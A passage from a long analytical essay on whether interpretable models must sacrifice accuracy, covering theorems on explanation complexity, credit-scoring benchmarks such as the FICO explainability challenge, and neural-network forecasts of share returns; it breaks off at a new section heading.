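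A small change can fix the theorem. Some probability models output only 0 or 1. If an explanation's output always differed from such a model's by less than one half, rounding it would reproduce the model exactly. The Complexity Gap Theorem rules this out when the explanation is much simpler than the model. So for some complex models, every simple explanation is off by at least one half on some input. Regulators cannot promise that every model they might allow will have a simple and faithful explanation, but any particular model may still have one.

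These three terms mean different things from those in the "Quant 4.0" triangle, though they look similar. In the proof, capability means only complexity, and the lender's tiny additions made the scorecard more complex without making it better at anything. Explanation error is the gap between the explanation and the model, which is a lack of fidelity. The theorem has no term for versatility or for accuracy, which depends on the gap between the model's predictions and what borrowers do.

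### Errors on applicants who do not exist

Rao distinguishes worst-case error, the largest gap between explanation and model over all possible inputs, from expected error, the average gap over the inputs that occur in some population. Both main theorems are about worst-case error, which counts even inputs that would never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. A summary that is wrong only about such applicants would not harm a lender. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on the theorems, makes the same point with a summary that could match a diagnostic model on every eye scan a clinic will ever see and differ only on physically impossible measurements.

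One of Rao's lemmas would extend the result to expected error, but its proof fails if some inputs never occur. Suppose a model follows a scorecard for every applicant who could exist and a huge patternless table for all other inputs. The scorecard is much simpler than the model, yet its expected error is zero. The proof does not account for the bits needed to store the table.

Expected error can be unavoidable for some models, however. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,048,576 possible kinds of applicant, and a coin toss could have set a model's decision for each. Rao states that for almost every such model, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of decisions is wrong for at least a quarter of applicants. This is too strong, because an explanation could store three quarters of the table, give the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong for at most an eighth. But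 the argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which here is about 189,000 bits, far longer than any scorecard. It has little bearing on lending, because nobody could learn such a table from data. The outcomes for 900,000 kinds of applicant would not help predict the others, so a black box would fail too.

Structure in real data can reduce the size of an explanation. Suppose a model's output changes only gradually with its inputs. An explanation could divide each input into ten bands and record one output for each combination of bands, which takes 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. Rao shows that if the data lie in a region with fewer dimensions than there are inputs, the number of dimensions determines how fast the explanation grows. Correlated inputs can confine data to such a region, so the result may apply to lending. But ten dimensions would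 still require ten billion entries, so the theorem does not guarantee an explanation that anyone could read.

Explanations can also be local, which means they only have to match the model near one applicant. If the model is smooth and the neighbourhood is small, a single number is enough, as in "applicants very similar to you have a default risk of about 14%". This is simple and has high fidelity, but it gives no reason for the risk.

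Good fidelity on today's applicants may not last. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a modest shift towards rare cases where an explanation is wrong can expose its error while leaving the underlying model unaffected. Suppose a summary misstates a lender's model only for self-employed people, who make up 1% of applicants, so the summary is right for the other 99%. If the lender starts advertising to the self-employed and their share rises to 15%, the summary is right for only 85% of applicants, although neither it nor the model has changed. *The Explainability Trilemma* therefore recommends that firms record which population their fidelity claim covers and watch for changes in that population.

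### A theorem with a term for performance

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* comes closer to the triangle, because its theorem includes how well the AI performs. Apart from constants and a small logarithmic term, the result is

prediction loss + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output

The prediction loss is −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the AI assigned to the correct output y for the input x. The loss is close to zero when the AI is confident and right. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that anyone who has it can calculate the AI's probabilities to any precision.

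The proof uses the explanation to compress the correct output, y. Someone with the explanation can recover the AI's probabilities and use them to design a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. Encoding y then takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the encoded output are together enough to produce y, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that produces y.

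The right-hand side of the inequality may be large for a chatbot's long answer, in which case a well-performing AI needs a long explanation. For a loan, the correct output is "default" or "no default", and a very short program can print either. The inequality therefore barely constrains credit models, and it allows an accurate one to have a short, completely faithful explanation. The paper also accepts that there would be no conflict in any field if a short program could capture the true relationship. It only hypothesizes that language has no such program, based on how poorly computers wrote before large language models.

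### How long an explanation takes to compute

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) counts one type of model as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less time to answer specific questions about one of its decisions. To simplify the mathematics, the paper considers only models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

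One question about a refused loan application is how few facts would have to change for the lender to approve it. Another is which facts form a sufficient reason, a set that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. For example, a missed payment and high card use might be enough for a refusal at any income and in any job. A computer can check a proposed sufficient reason or look for the smallest one. It can also hold some facts fixed and count how many combinations of the others would lead to approval. Ten other yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations. If 51 of those lead to approval, an applicant with the fixed facts has about a 5% chance of approval, assuming that all combinations are equally common.

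In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no fast method works in every case, unless standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP are wrong.

| Question about a refusal | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
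| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many combinations of the other facts lead to approval? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

The fewest changes that would reverse a decision are easy to find for a linear model because the effects add up. Suppose an applicant is 30 points short, and could gain 25 points by clearing a missed payment, 15 by using less of their card limit and 10 by staying longer in a job. A computer can take the largest gains first and find that two changes are enough. In a neural network, two changes that do nothing separately may reverse the decision together, so ranking them one at a time can fail. With 40 inputs, there are 658,008 ways to choose five to change. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for neural networks by showing that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for vertex cover, the famously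 hard problem of finding the fewest junctions that touch every road in a network.

The results clearly separate neural networks from trees, but trees and linear models each do better on one question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models and hard even for a single tree. Counting combinations is easier for trees. It is hard for linear models in general, but fast when the weights are small whole numbers, like the points on a scorecard.

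Boosted trees and random forests are more like neural networks in this respect. Both are ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same four questions and the calculation of Shapley values are all hard for ensembles of trees, even if each tree is very small. The exception is the additive case, where each tree splits only once, so there are no interactions between inputs. With yes-or-no inputs, the ensemble is then a linear model, and the first three questions in the table can be answered quickly.

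Limiting the number of trees makes explanations easier to compute than limiting the size of each tree does. For a fixed number of trees, a computer can answer every question except the smallest sufficient reason by checking every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, which is easy, but 500 such trees have about 10⁹⁰³. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter, although a person may find the deep trees no easier to read than the shallow ones.

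Explaining a combination of linear models can be hard even when there are only two. Suppose a lender approves an application only if both models approve it, and one requires a total of at least 100 while the other requires the same total to be at most 100. To reverse a refusal, the computer has to find changes that bring the total to exactly 100, which is another well-known hard problem. If the lender added the models' raw scores instead of counting votes, the result would be a single linear model and this difficulty would disappear.

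Some answers to these questions are useless because they rely on impossible applicants, like the 19-year-old with 25 years in a job. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) added a second model that checks whether an applicant is realistic, and allowed only explanations based on applicants who pass. Finding the smallest change for a decision tree is normally fast, but it becomes hard if the checker is a neural network. It also becomes hard for a linear model with a linear checker, for much the same reason as with two linear models that vote. It stays fast for a tree with another tree as its checker. Ignoring unrealistic applicants can make a simple summary more faithful, but it can also make exact answers harder to compute.

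The difficulty of computing an explanation also depends on whether it covers one decision or the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) found that the two often differ strictly in how much computation they need.

All of these results describe the worst case as models grow. A neural network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only about a million possible combinations of answers, and a computer can try them all. This is impossible with hundreds of inputs, but methods that handle most cases well may exist. An explanation that takes a long time to compute can still be easy to understand. "Clear your missed payment and we will approve you" is as short for a neural network as for a simple model, and the lender can confirm it by running the model once more. The sentence can be exactly true of a model of any complexity without contradicting the Complexity Gap Theorem, because it does not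 reproduce the whole model.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

None of these theorems establishes the three-way claim. They concern explanations of a given complex model, whereas the claim requires that no simple model could do the same job as accurately. (Other impossibility results, such as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), are about ranking a model's inputs by importance.)

A simple model can be a poor explanation of a black box and still be just as accurate. Suppose a black box and a scorecard each make the wrong prediction for 100 out of 1,000 borrowers, including 40 that both get wrong. The two models disagree about 120 borrowers, so the scorecard's fidelity, the share of predictions that match the black box's, is only 88%, but both models are 90% accurate. Low fidelity therefore does not prove that simpler models are less accurate, and Rudin could still be right that accurate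 simple models are common in lending.

High fidelity, on the other hand, can disprove a trade-off. If a readable summary agrees with a black box on 99% of the people a lender actually sees, its error rate can be at most one percentage point higher than the black box's. The lender could then use the summary as its model, and if that loss is acceptable, the task has no trade-off. This applies only to summaries that give a prediction for everyone, so a short true statement about one applicant could not replace the model.

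Some theory is more favourable to simple models. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied when a small decision tree built from simple yes-or-no rules can approximate a complicated model. They proved that if there is even a weak guarantee about how deep the trees need to be, then some fixed depth is enough for any level of accuracy and any population, although a tree of that depth could still be too large for anyone to read.

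Rao's paper also contains a simple counting argument that bears more directly on the three-way trade-off than either of its main theorems. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k bits, so a method that produces only models this short has fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ to choose from. Ten yes-or-no inputs distinguish 1,024 kinds of applicant, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible ways to approve or refuse them. Models of up to 500 bits can match fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ of these. So no method can produce a short, perfectly accurate model for every possible relationship.

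This is a real conflict, but it is between simplicity, accuracy and flexibility, not versatility. Almost all of those relationships have no pattern, so no method could learn them from a sample of borrowers. A bank may need models for mortgages, cards, car loans and a few dozen other products, and the counting argument does not rule out a short, accurate model for each one.

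## Credit scoring: how much accuracy a transparent model gives up

No theorem settles whether a short, accurate model exists for each of a bank's products, so the question has to be tested on data. For decades, credit researchers have built transparent and black-box models from the same records and compared them on the same unseen borrowers. The transparent model is usually logistic regression, the industry standard. The main comparisons below report the AUC, and one AUC point is a difference of 0.01.

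The result depends heavily on how much care goes into the transparent model. A plain logistic regression gives each input a straight-line effect on the z scale, which a scorecard avoids by cutting the input into bands. One common method, weight of evidence, replaces each band with the number

ln(share of all good borrowers in the band / share of all defaulters in the band)

If a band contains 20% of the good borrowers and 40% of the defaulters, its value is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. The regression then needs one weight per input, and a reader can still look up the effect of every band. A black box may beat a plain regression because the regression lacks these bands, so it is fairer to compare the black box with a scorecard.

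### The 41-method benchmark

In 2003 Bart Baesens and colleagues compared 17 methods on eight sets of credit records. Neural networks had the best AUC, but their lead over logistic regression was small enough to be chance. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, repeated the exercise with 41 methods, including the forests and boosting that the earlier study had left out. The published version has eight data sets. The working paper by Lessmann, Seow and colleagues has seven, and gives these AUCs for logistic regression and for random forests, the best of the standard methods:

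| Data set | Borrowers | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.0 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.784 | 0.789 | 0.5 |
| Benelux lender 1 | 3,123 | 0.773 | 0.794 | 2.1 |
| Benelux lender 2 | 7,190 | 0.791 | 0.805 | 1.4 |
| UK lender | 30,000 | 0.720 | 0.742 | 2.2 |
| PAKDD 2010 contest | 50,000 | 0.626 | 0.643 | 1.7 |
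| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.693 | 0.864 | 17.1 |

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, describe the benchmark's result as "consistent 3–5 AUC-point gains" for methods that combine many models. The working paper's results do not support this. The average gap in the table is 3.6 points, but no data set has a gap between 3 and 5. Six have gaps of 2.2 points or less, averaging 1.3, and Give Me Some Credit pulls the overall average up. The most accurate method, which selects and averages models from a library of about 1,000, beat logistic regression by 4.2 points on average, or by 2.1 without Give Me Some Credit. None of its gaps was between 3 and 5 either. The extra data set in the published version may shift the averages, but it is unlikely to have made the gains consistent.

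Much of the 17-point gap on Give Me Some Credit, the largest of the seven datasets, probably comes from forcing straight lines onto inputs that do not follow them. The researchers applied weight of evidence to categories, such as type of housing, but left numbers as they were, so the regression fitted a straight line to each numeric input. On the same data, a single CART decision tree scored 0.797, which closes 10 of the 17 points, and an old statistical method that allows curved boundaries scored 0.811. A banded scorecard might have closed most of the gap, but the benchmark did not include one.

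The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Logistic regression was significantly worse than random forests by AUC, but it ranked fourth out of 24 methods by Brier score, and its gap to random forests on that score could have been due to chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). AUC is enough for a lender that only ranks applicants, but a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities also needs those probabilities to be accurate.

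These tests may overstate the advantage of black boxes. Lessmann and colleagues trained each model on a random half of the records and tested it on the other half, so no model was tested on later borrowers in a changed economy. They accept that laboratory comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of advanced methods. Lenders also observe repayment only for people they approved, so the data cannot show how either kind of model would have ranked the people they refused. Still, the benchmark was a great improvement on earlier comparisons. Among the 45 they reviewed, the median study used one data set, and the median number of borrowers was 959.

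### Boosted trees, deep networks and a 2026 result

The benchmark was too early to include XGBoost, a fast and popular program for building boosted trees. Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, compared it with logistic regression, single trees, forests and several neural networks on ten data sets of 690 to 150,000 borrowers. They ranked ten methods by AUC on each data set. XGBoost had the best average rank, 2.4, followed by forests at 2.9 and a network with one hidden layer at 3.1. Logistic regression averaged 4.1, ahead of a network with five hidden layers at 5.8. The extra layers made prediction worse on these data, although the chart in "Quant 4.0" puts deep networks at the accurate end. Gunnarsson and colleagues suggest that most credit data sets are too small for deep learning to find complex patterns in them.

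They also estimated how likely a gap is to matter in practice, treating two methods as equivalent if their AUCs were within one point. They found a 58% probability that XGBoost is better than logistic regression by more than one point, a 40% probability that the two are equivalent, and a 0.2% probability that logistic regression is better by more than one point. When they measured the lender's profit instead of the AUC, equivalence became the most likely outcome at 66%, and the probability of a meaningful lead for XGBoost fell to 27%. As in the 2015 benchmark, they converted only the categorical variables to weight-of-evidence values. They tried 108 settings for XGBoost and one for logistic regression, which had nothing to tune, but they could have put equivalent effort into logistic regression by banding the numeric variables.

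Kanziga and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a real loss, because their logistic regression uses weight of evidence throughout, so missing bands cannot explain its lower score. On records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, it scored about 0.719 and XGBoost about 0.775, a gap of 5.6 points. Either the bands were badly placed, or interactions between inputs matter a great deal for these customers. Boosted trees with one split each would help show which, since they can set their own bands but cannot represent interactions. If such a model matched XGBoost, a better scorecard could too.

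Kanziga and colleagues also predicted which adults in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda have a bank account. Logistic regression scored about 0.854 and XGBoost about 0.873. This 1.9-point gap is only indirect evidence about credit, because having an account is not the same as repaying a loan. In both cases, a hybrid that adds a boosted correction to the scorecard came within half a point of XGBoost or slightly beat it, but the correction is a black box.

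A lender can also constrain a black-box model without replacing it. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe an experiment on loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. They and their colleagues trained XGBoost twice, once without constraints and once with rules that let predicted risk move only in the expected direction, so that higher income, for example, could never raise it. The rules lowered accuracy in the second decimal place. They also pulled predictions towards the average, so the model was less able to pick out the safest and riskiest applicants. The constrained model is easier to defend to an applicant, but it is still a sum of many trees, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy a fully transparent model would lose.

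### The FICO challenge

The best-known contest between transparent models and black boxes took place in 2018. FICO, which produces the most widely used credit scores in the United States, released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, which let owners borrow against their homes. Each record had 23 inputs from credit bureaus, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts and the percentage of accounts never in arrears. The task was to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind in the first two years. About half the borrowers did, because FICO had selected a risky group.

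Entering a transparent model in the competition was unusual, but it hardly broke the rules. The announcement on Data Science Central asked for models with "both high accuracy and explainability". The transparent entry itself, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), says that the guidelines asked for explanations but not necessarily for a readable model. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) says instead that the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team "did not follow the rules" and submitted a model people could read. Rudin was on that team, which was mostly from Duke University.

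The Duke model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has a small banded scorecard that gives its own probability of default, and a weighted sum of the ten probabilities gives the final one. In a fuller paper, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, the team compared it with other methods by training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. The model was right about 73.8% of borrowers. The AUCs below are for the original inputs and for the same inputs in the team's bands:

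| Method | Original inputs | Banded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Duke model | – | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Small neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Single decision tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

On the original inputs, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 1.1 points. Banding added 3.0 points to logistic regression, which erased the gap. Part of the benefit may come from missing values, which FICO had recorded as −7, −8 and −9. The team put these codes in separate categories when banding, whereas a regression on the original numbers would handle −9 as a very low value. The Duke model scored higher than the other banded models, but its AUC typically varied by about 2.5 points between test groups, so the lead doesn't prove that it is better. Neither the Duke model nor the much simpler banded regression gave up any measurable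 accuracy.

One of the 23 inputs, the "external risk estimate", weakens the example somewhat. Chen and colleagues describe it as "a consolidated version of risk markers", and the Duke model puts it in a group of its own. It looks like a credit score itself, so another model may have done some of the difficult work of combining risk markers before the contest began. The Duke model can show a borrower that a low external estimate raised their risk, but not what lowered the estimate.

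According to FICO's announcement of the winners, the top entry scored highest in a test of how useful its explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to go through. Accuracy did not decide the prizes. FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and the Duke team received a separate recognition award.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin saw the contest as an example of a wider problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that people should design readable models instead. Her case rests partly on the faults of explanations and partly on the claim that readable models lose little or no accuracy.

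Chen and colleagues point out that an explanation that doesn't always agree with the model will sometimes be wrong, which gives users reason to distrust both. A true reason can also mislead. A lender might refuse one applicant for having too many accounts and approve another with just as many, because the decision also depended on facts the lender left out of the explanation. This objection applies most to summaries of a whole model and least to exact statements of what would reverse one decision.

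Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper gives an example from commercial credit scores. A borrower may be praised for low card use but warned that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The paper says these messages seem contradictory, because the borrower cannot tell whether to use more credit or less. However, a transparent scorecard with separate points for card use and number of accounts could produce the same two messages. It would help the borrower to know how many points each factor carries. A scorecard can show this and a secret formula does not, so the problem in this example is secrecy as much as complexity.

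Rudin also stresses errors in the data. Slides on the Philadelphia Fed's website list assumptions that users of a black box make, including that the data were entered correctly. If applicants can see that a missed payment lowered their score by 25 points, and they never missed one, they can easily spot the error. With a black box, the same error may go unnoticed, and Rudin argues that an explanation would then give the result "unnecessary authority".

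The stronger version of the claim about accuracy, from the slides, is that for tabular data "most machine learning methods are equally accurate, including sparse models", meaning models with few terms. Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a blog post by a data practitioner, calls the article on the FICO contest hyperbolic. It prefers a more careful version from one of Rudin's tutorials, that most methods perform similarly if they are properly tuned and the inputs are meaningful in themselves. The FICO results fit both versions, but the 5.6-point gap in Taiwan does not fit the stronger one. Several of the gaps in the 2015 benchmark are too large for a big lender to ignore, although a well-built scorecard might have narrowed them.

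### A comparison across nearly 100 data sets

Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Theodoros Evgeniou compared black boxes with small rule sets, small trees and simple linear models on nearly 100 standard data sets, going well beyond credit. INSEAD's *Does Making AI More Accurate Make It Harder to Understand?*, which Martens and Evgeniou wrote with François Candelon, summarises the work and reports that a more explainable model could be used for almost 70% of the data sets "without sacrificing accuracy".

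That figure needs some caution. The article does not define a sacrifice, and if it ignores losses of one point, a stricter test could give a much lower share. It lists bankruptcy prediction and pricing among its subjects but does not say how many data sets were financial. On the other hand, it says that people can follow only about seven rules, a strict standard of readability that a scorecard with 23 inputs would not meet.

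If the 70% holds up, it contradicts the claim that more explainability usually means worse prediction, at least for tabular data. It is consistent with the triangle, because each of these models gives up versatility by doing only one job. *Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, reaches a similar position through philosophical argument. They say a real trade-off exists only when no available option meets both goals and neither option is clearly better. They argue that once people specify where and why they will use a model, they can either find one that meets both goals or see which option is better for the purpose. Specifying a use in this way is much the same as giving up versatility, but a lender loses little by it because it can reuse the scorecard method for its next product.

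### Why the gaps are often small

Credit inputs are already close to the form a model needs. Chen and colleagues observe that most algorithms do about equally well when each input is meaningful by itself, because they do not have to learn how to represent the problem. For example, the percentage of accounts never in arrears summarizes years of payments in a measure that someone at a credit bureau chose to calculate. An image model, by contrast, has to combine thousands of pixels into edges and shapes, because a single pixel does not indicate whether a photograph shows a cat.

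A model can also get default rates wrong without lowering its AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people. In the earlier example, the default rate was 2% for borrowers with neither warning sign, 5% for those with only high card use, 6% for those with only a missed payment, and 14% for those with both. The best additive model missed every rate by 1.25 percentage points but kept the groups in the right order, so its AUC is identical to that of a model with the interaction. The errors would affect a lender that set interest rates from these probabilities, but not one that only ranked applicants.

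Even perfect knowledge of those four rates would give an AUC of only 0.68 if the groups were the same size, because most people with both warning signs repay and some people with neither default. No model can predict a job loss or an illness after the loan begins from the credit file alone, which limits how much more accurate a black box can be than a transparent model. A lender that only counted warning signs, and so treated the 5% and 6% groups as equal, would get an AUC of 0.679 instead of 0.684.

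Noise also makes complicated patterns hard to learn. With 1,000 past borrowers in each group, the 5% group would show more defaults than the 6% group about one time in six by chance. A flexible model fitted to hundreds of such small differences will get many of them backwards. The crude count leaves out these differences and loses little accuracy.

The result is often a large Rashomon set, the collection of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. The FICO results include a small sample of such a set. Of the 15 models on banded inputs, eight had AUCs between 0.795 and 0.806. They ranged from ordinary logistic regression to a four-layer neural network.

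Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues have developed Rudin's point that noise leads analysts to use simpler models. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as accurate as the best, so there is a good chance that at least one has some other property the lender wants, such as whole-number points or a predicted risk that never falls as debt rises. The lender can search for such a model without expecting to lose much accuracy.

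The argument requires good simple approximations and enough noise, and either condition can fail. If a strong interaction changed the order of borrowers, no additive model would be a good approximation. A large amount of data can also make up for noise. With 10,000 borrowers in each group instead of 1,000, the 5% and 6% groups would appear in the wrong order only about one time in a thousand. More data lets a flexible model learn such small differences correctly, though individual borrowers remain just as hard to predict. The largest data set in these comparisons has 150,000 borrowers, and a big bank may have millions, so accuracy gaps at big banks could be larger than in these benchmarks.

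Better data could also widen the gap. What counts as noise depends on the data the lender has, and daily bank transactions might show signs of a lost job that don't appear in a credit file. Gunnarsson and colleagues mention promising results with mobile phone records and text, which do not come as a few meaningful numbers. Finally, a large Rashomon set need not contain a readable model. It could consist of a thousand slightly different forests, all nearly as accurate as the best model and all equally hard to follow.

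### What two AUC points are worth

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default. If a better model lowers the default rate from 3.0% to 2.8%, the lender has 200 fewer defaults and saves $1.2 million.

By a rough calculation, saving the $1.2 million would require a model about two AUC points better. The calculation assumes that 125,000 people apply, that 5% of them would default, and that the lender approves the 100,000 with the lowest predicted risk. It also assumes that the scores of good borrowers and defaulters follow bell curves of the same width. A model with an AUC of 0.75 then gives a default rate of 3.0% among approved borrowers, and lowering that rate to 2.8% requires an AUC of about 0.769. The difference is close to the gap between forests and plain logistic regression for several lenders in the 2015 benchmark.

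That comes to $12 per loan. Lessmann and colleagues argue that small gains in accuracy pay off in consumer lending because the lender buys the hardware, software and training once and applies the model hundreds of thousands of times. At that rate, a bank with five million loans would save $60 million a year, which would pay for a large team to test and explain a black box. It would also pay for a serious attempt to build a scorecard that is just as accurate.

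A lender with 2,000 loans would avoid four defaults and save $24,000. It would also struggle to tell whether the new model had worked, because it would have about 60 defaults a year and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by seven or eight.

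## Return forecasting: whether more complex models predict better

Investors face a more severe version of the small lender's problem, because chance accounts for so much of the movement in share prices that it can take decades to tell a good forecast from a useless one. Neural networks performed best in the best-known comparison of methods for forecasting share returns, although so much randomness ought to favour simple models.

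### Why returns are harder to predict than defaults

Public data contain very little information about next month's share returns, far less than a credit file contains about whether someone will repay. This is because share prices already reflect most of what investors know and move mainly in response to news. The R² of return forecasts rarely exceeds 5%, according to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026).

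Return histories are also short. A bank that has made a million loans has a million outcomes to learn from, but the US stock market produced only about 1,140 monthly returns between 1926 and 2020. If an input accounts for 0.4% of the variation in those returns, an analyst needs about 1,000 months, or 83 years, before the link is likely to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Using thousands of shares helps, but not in proportion to their number, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

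Finally, patterns in returns fade once people trade on them, whereas borrowers with missed payments do not become safer when lenders learn that they are risky. If investors learn that some kind of share tends to rise in January, they will buy it in December, and the pattern will disappear. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff reported that trading on 97 published predictors of share returns earned 58% less after publication. *Algometrics* (2026) makes the related point that once investors use a complex model, their trades change the prices it is supposed to predict.

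### What a monthly R² of 0.4% is worth

If the forecasts are sensibly scaled, an R² of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of √0.004, or about 0.06, between forecast and outcome. If both follow bell curves, such a forecast correctly predicts whether a return will be above or below average about 52% of the time. For a share whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 15%, it reduces the typical error from 15% to 14.97%.

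It can still be worth money. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson worked out how much a forecast can raise this ratio for someone who holds more of an asset when the forecast is high and less when it is low:

SR* = √((SR² + R²) / (1 − R²))

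SR is the Sharpe ratio from holding the asset, and SR* is the ratio with the forecast. If the stock market has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.13 and the forecast has an R² of 0.004, the new ratio is √((0.0169 + 0.004) / 0.996), or about 0.145. In annual terms (multiplying by √12), the ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.50, which is about 11% more return for the same risk. The forecast helps this much because R² is added to SR², which is only 0.0169. The formula leaves out trading costs and holds only if the investor knows how far to trust the forecast.

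### The comparison by Gu, Kelly and Xiu

Neural networks predicted returns best in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), which compared models using monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. The researchers had 94 characteristics for each share, such as company size, recent returns and how heavily people trade the share. They also multiplied each characteristic by each of eight measures of the economy and the market, such as the Treasury bill rate, and added 74 industry labels, for a total of 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 inputs.

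Gu and colleagues trained the models on the first 18 years of data, used the next 12 to choose the models' settings, and tested the models on the last 30, from 1987 to 2016. They refitted every model once a year, adding the latest data but never using data from the period being forecast.

They measured R² against a forecast of zero for every share rather than against each share's historical average return, because a single share's average is so noisy that it is easy to beat. A regression with three inputs has an R² of 3.74% against the historical average but only 0.16% against zero.

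They also turned each model's forecasts into a portfolio. Every month it bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, meaning that it borrowed and sold them in order to profit if they fell. Larger companies got larger weights. The table gives the main results, with annual Sharpe ratios before trading costs:

| Model | R², all shares | R², largest 1,000 | Sharpe ratio |
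|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 920 inputs | −3.46% | −11.28% | – |
| Linear regression, 3 inputs | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.61 |
| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% | 0.06% | 0.88 |
| Additive model with curves | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.63% | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.52% | 0.81 |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.40% | 0.70% | 1.20 |
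| Network, 4 layers | 0.39% | 0.67% | 1.35 |
| Network, 5 layers | 0.36% | 0.64% | 1.15 |

Having many parameters did no harm as long as the method limited overfitting. Plain regression on all 920 inputs had no such limit and did far worse than guessing zero, because it fitted chance patterns. The elastic net limits overfitting by shrinking coefficients and dropping inputs, and principal components regression does so by condensing the inputs into a few dozen combinations. The three-layer network has about 30,000 weights, many more than plain regression, but its training included several safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping early and averaging over many networks.

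Gu and colleagues attribute the gains of trees and networks to interactions. Their main evidence is that the additive model, which had curves but no interactions, did no better than the best linear methods. This comparison is imperfect because the 920 inputs already included products of share characteristics and economic measures, so even the linear models had some interactions. But their simulations also support this explanation. Linear methods predicted best when the artificial returns followed a purely linear rule, and trees and networks predicted best when the rule included curves and interactions.

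The network's interactions are specific enough to describe. For example, shares that do well one month tend to do slightly worse the next. In the three-layer network, this reversal is strongest for small companies, and for large companies it appears mainly after a month of gains. No additive model can represent this dependence on company size. In the FICO contest, by contrast, banding the inputs of a logistic regression was enough to match boosted trees.

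The networks' lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Gu and colleagues tested whether the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, and the three-layer network scored 2.13 against the three-input regression. The threshold for significance is 1.64 for a single comparison, but it rises to 2.64 because they made twelve. The network scored only 1.19 against principal components regression. So thirty years of data on thousands of shares could not rule out that the best network and the best linear method are equally accurate.

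The differences between the portfolios are larger. The four-layer network's portfolio earned 2.26% a month on average, against 0.94% for the three-input regression. Gu and colleagues also added up the forecasts for individual shares to predict the S&P 500 index. An investor who used the three-layer network to decide how much of the index to hold would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 from holding the index throughout.

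Gu and colleagues call neural networks "among the least transparent" of these tools, but also think "black box" is partly a misnomer, because anyone can inspect how the forecasts respond to the inputs. They set each input to zero in turn and measured how much R² fell. All the methods ranked the inputs similarly, with recent price trends first, followed by how easily a share trades and how volatile its price is. A fund can use these rankings to see which inputs matter, but not why the network chose a particular share this month.

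### After trading costs and in later years

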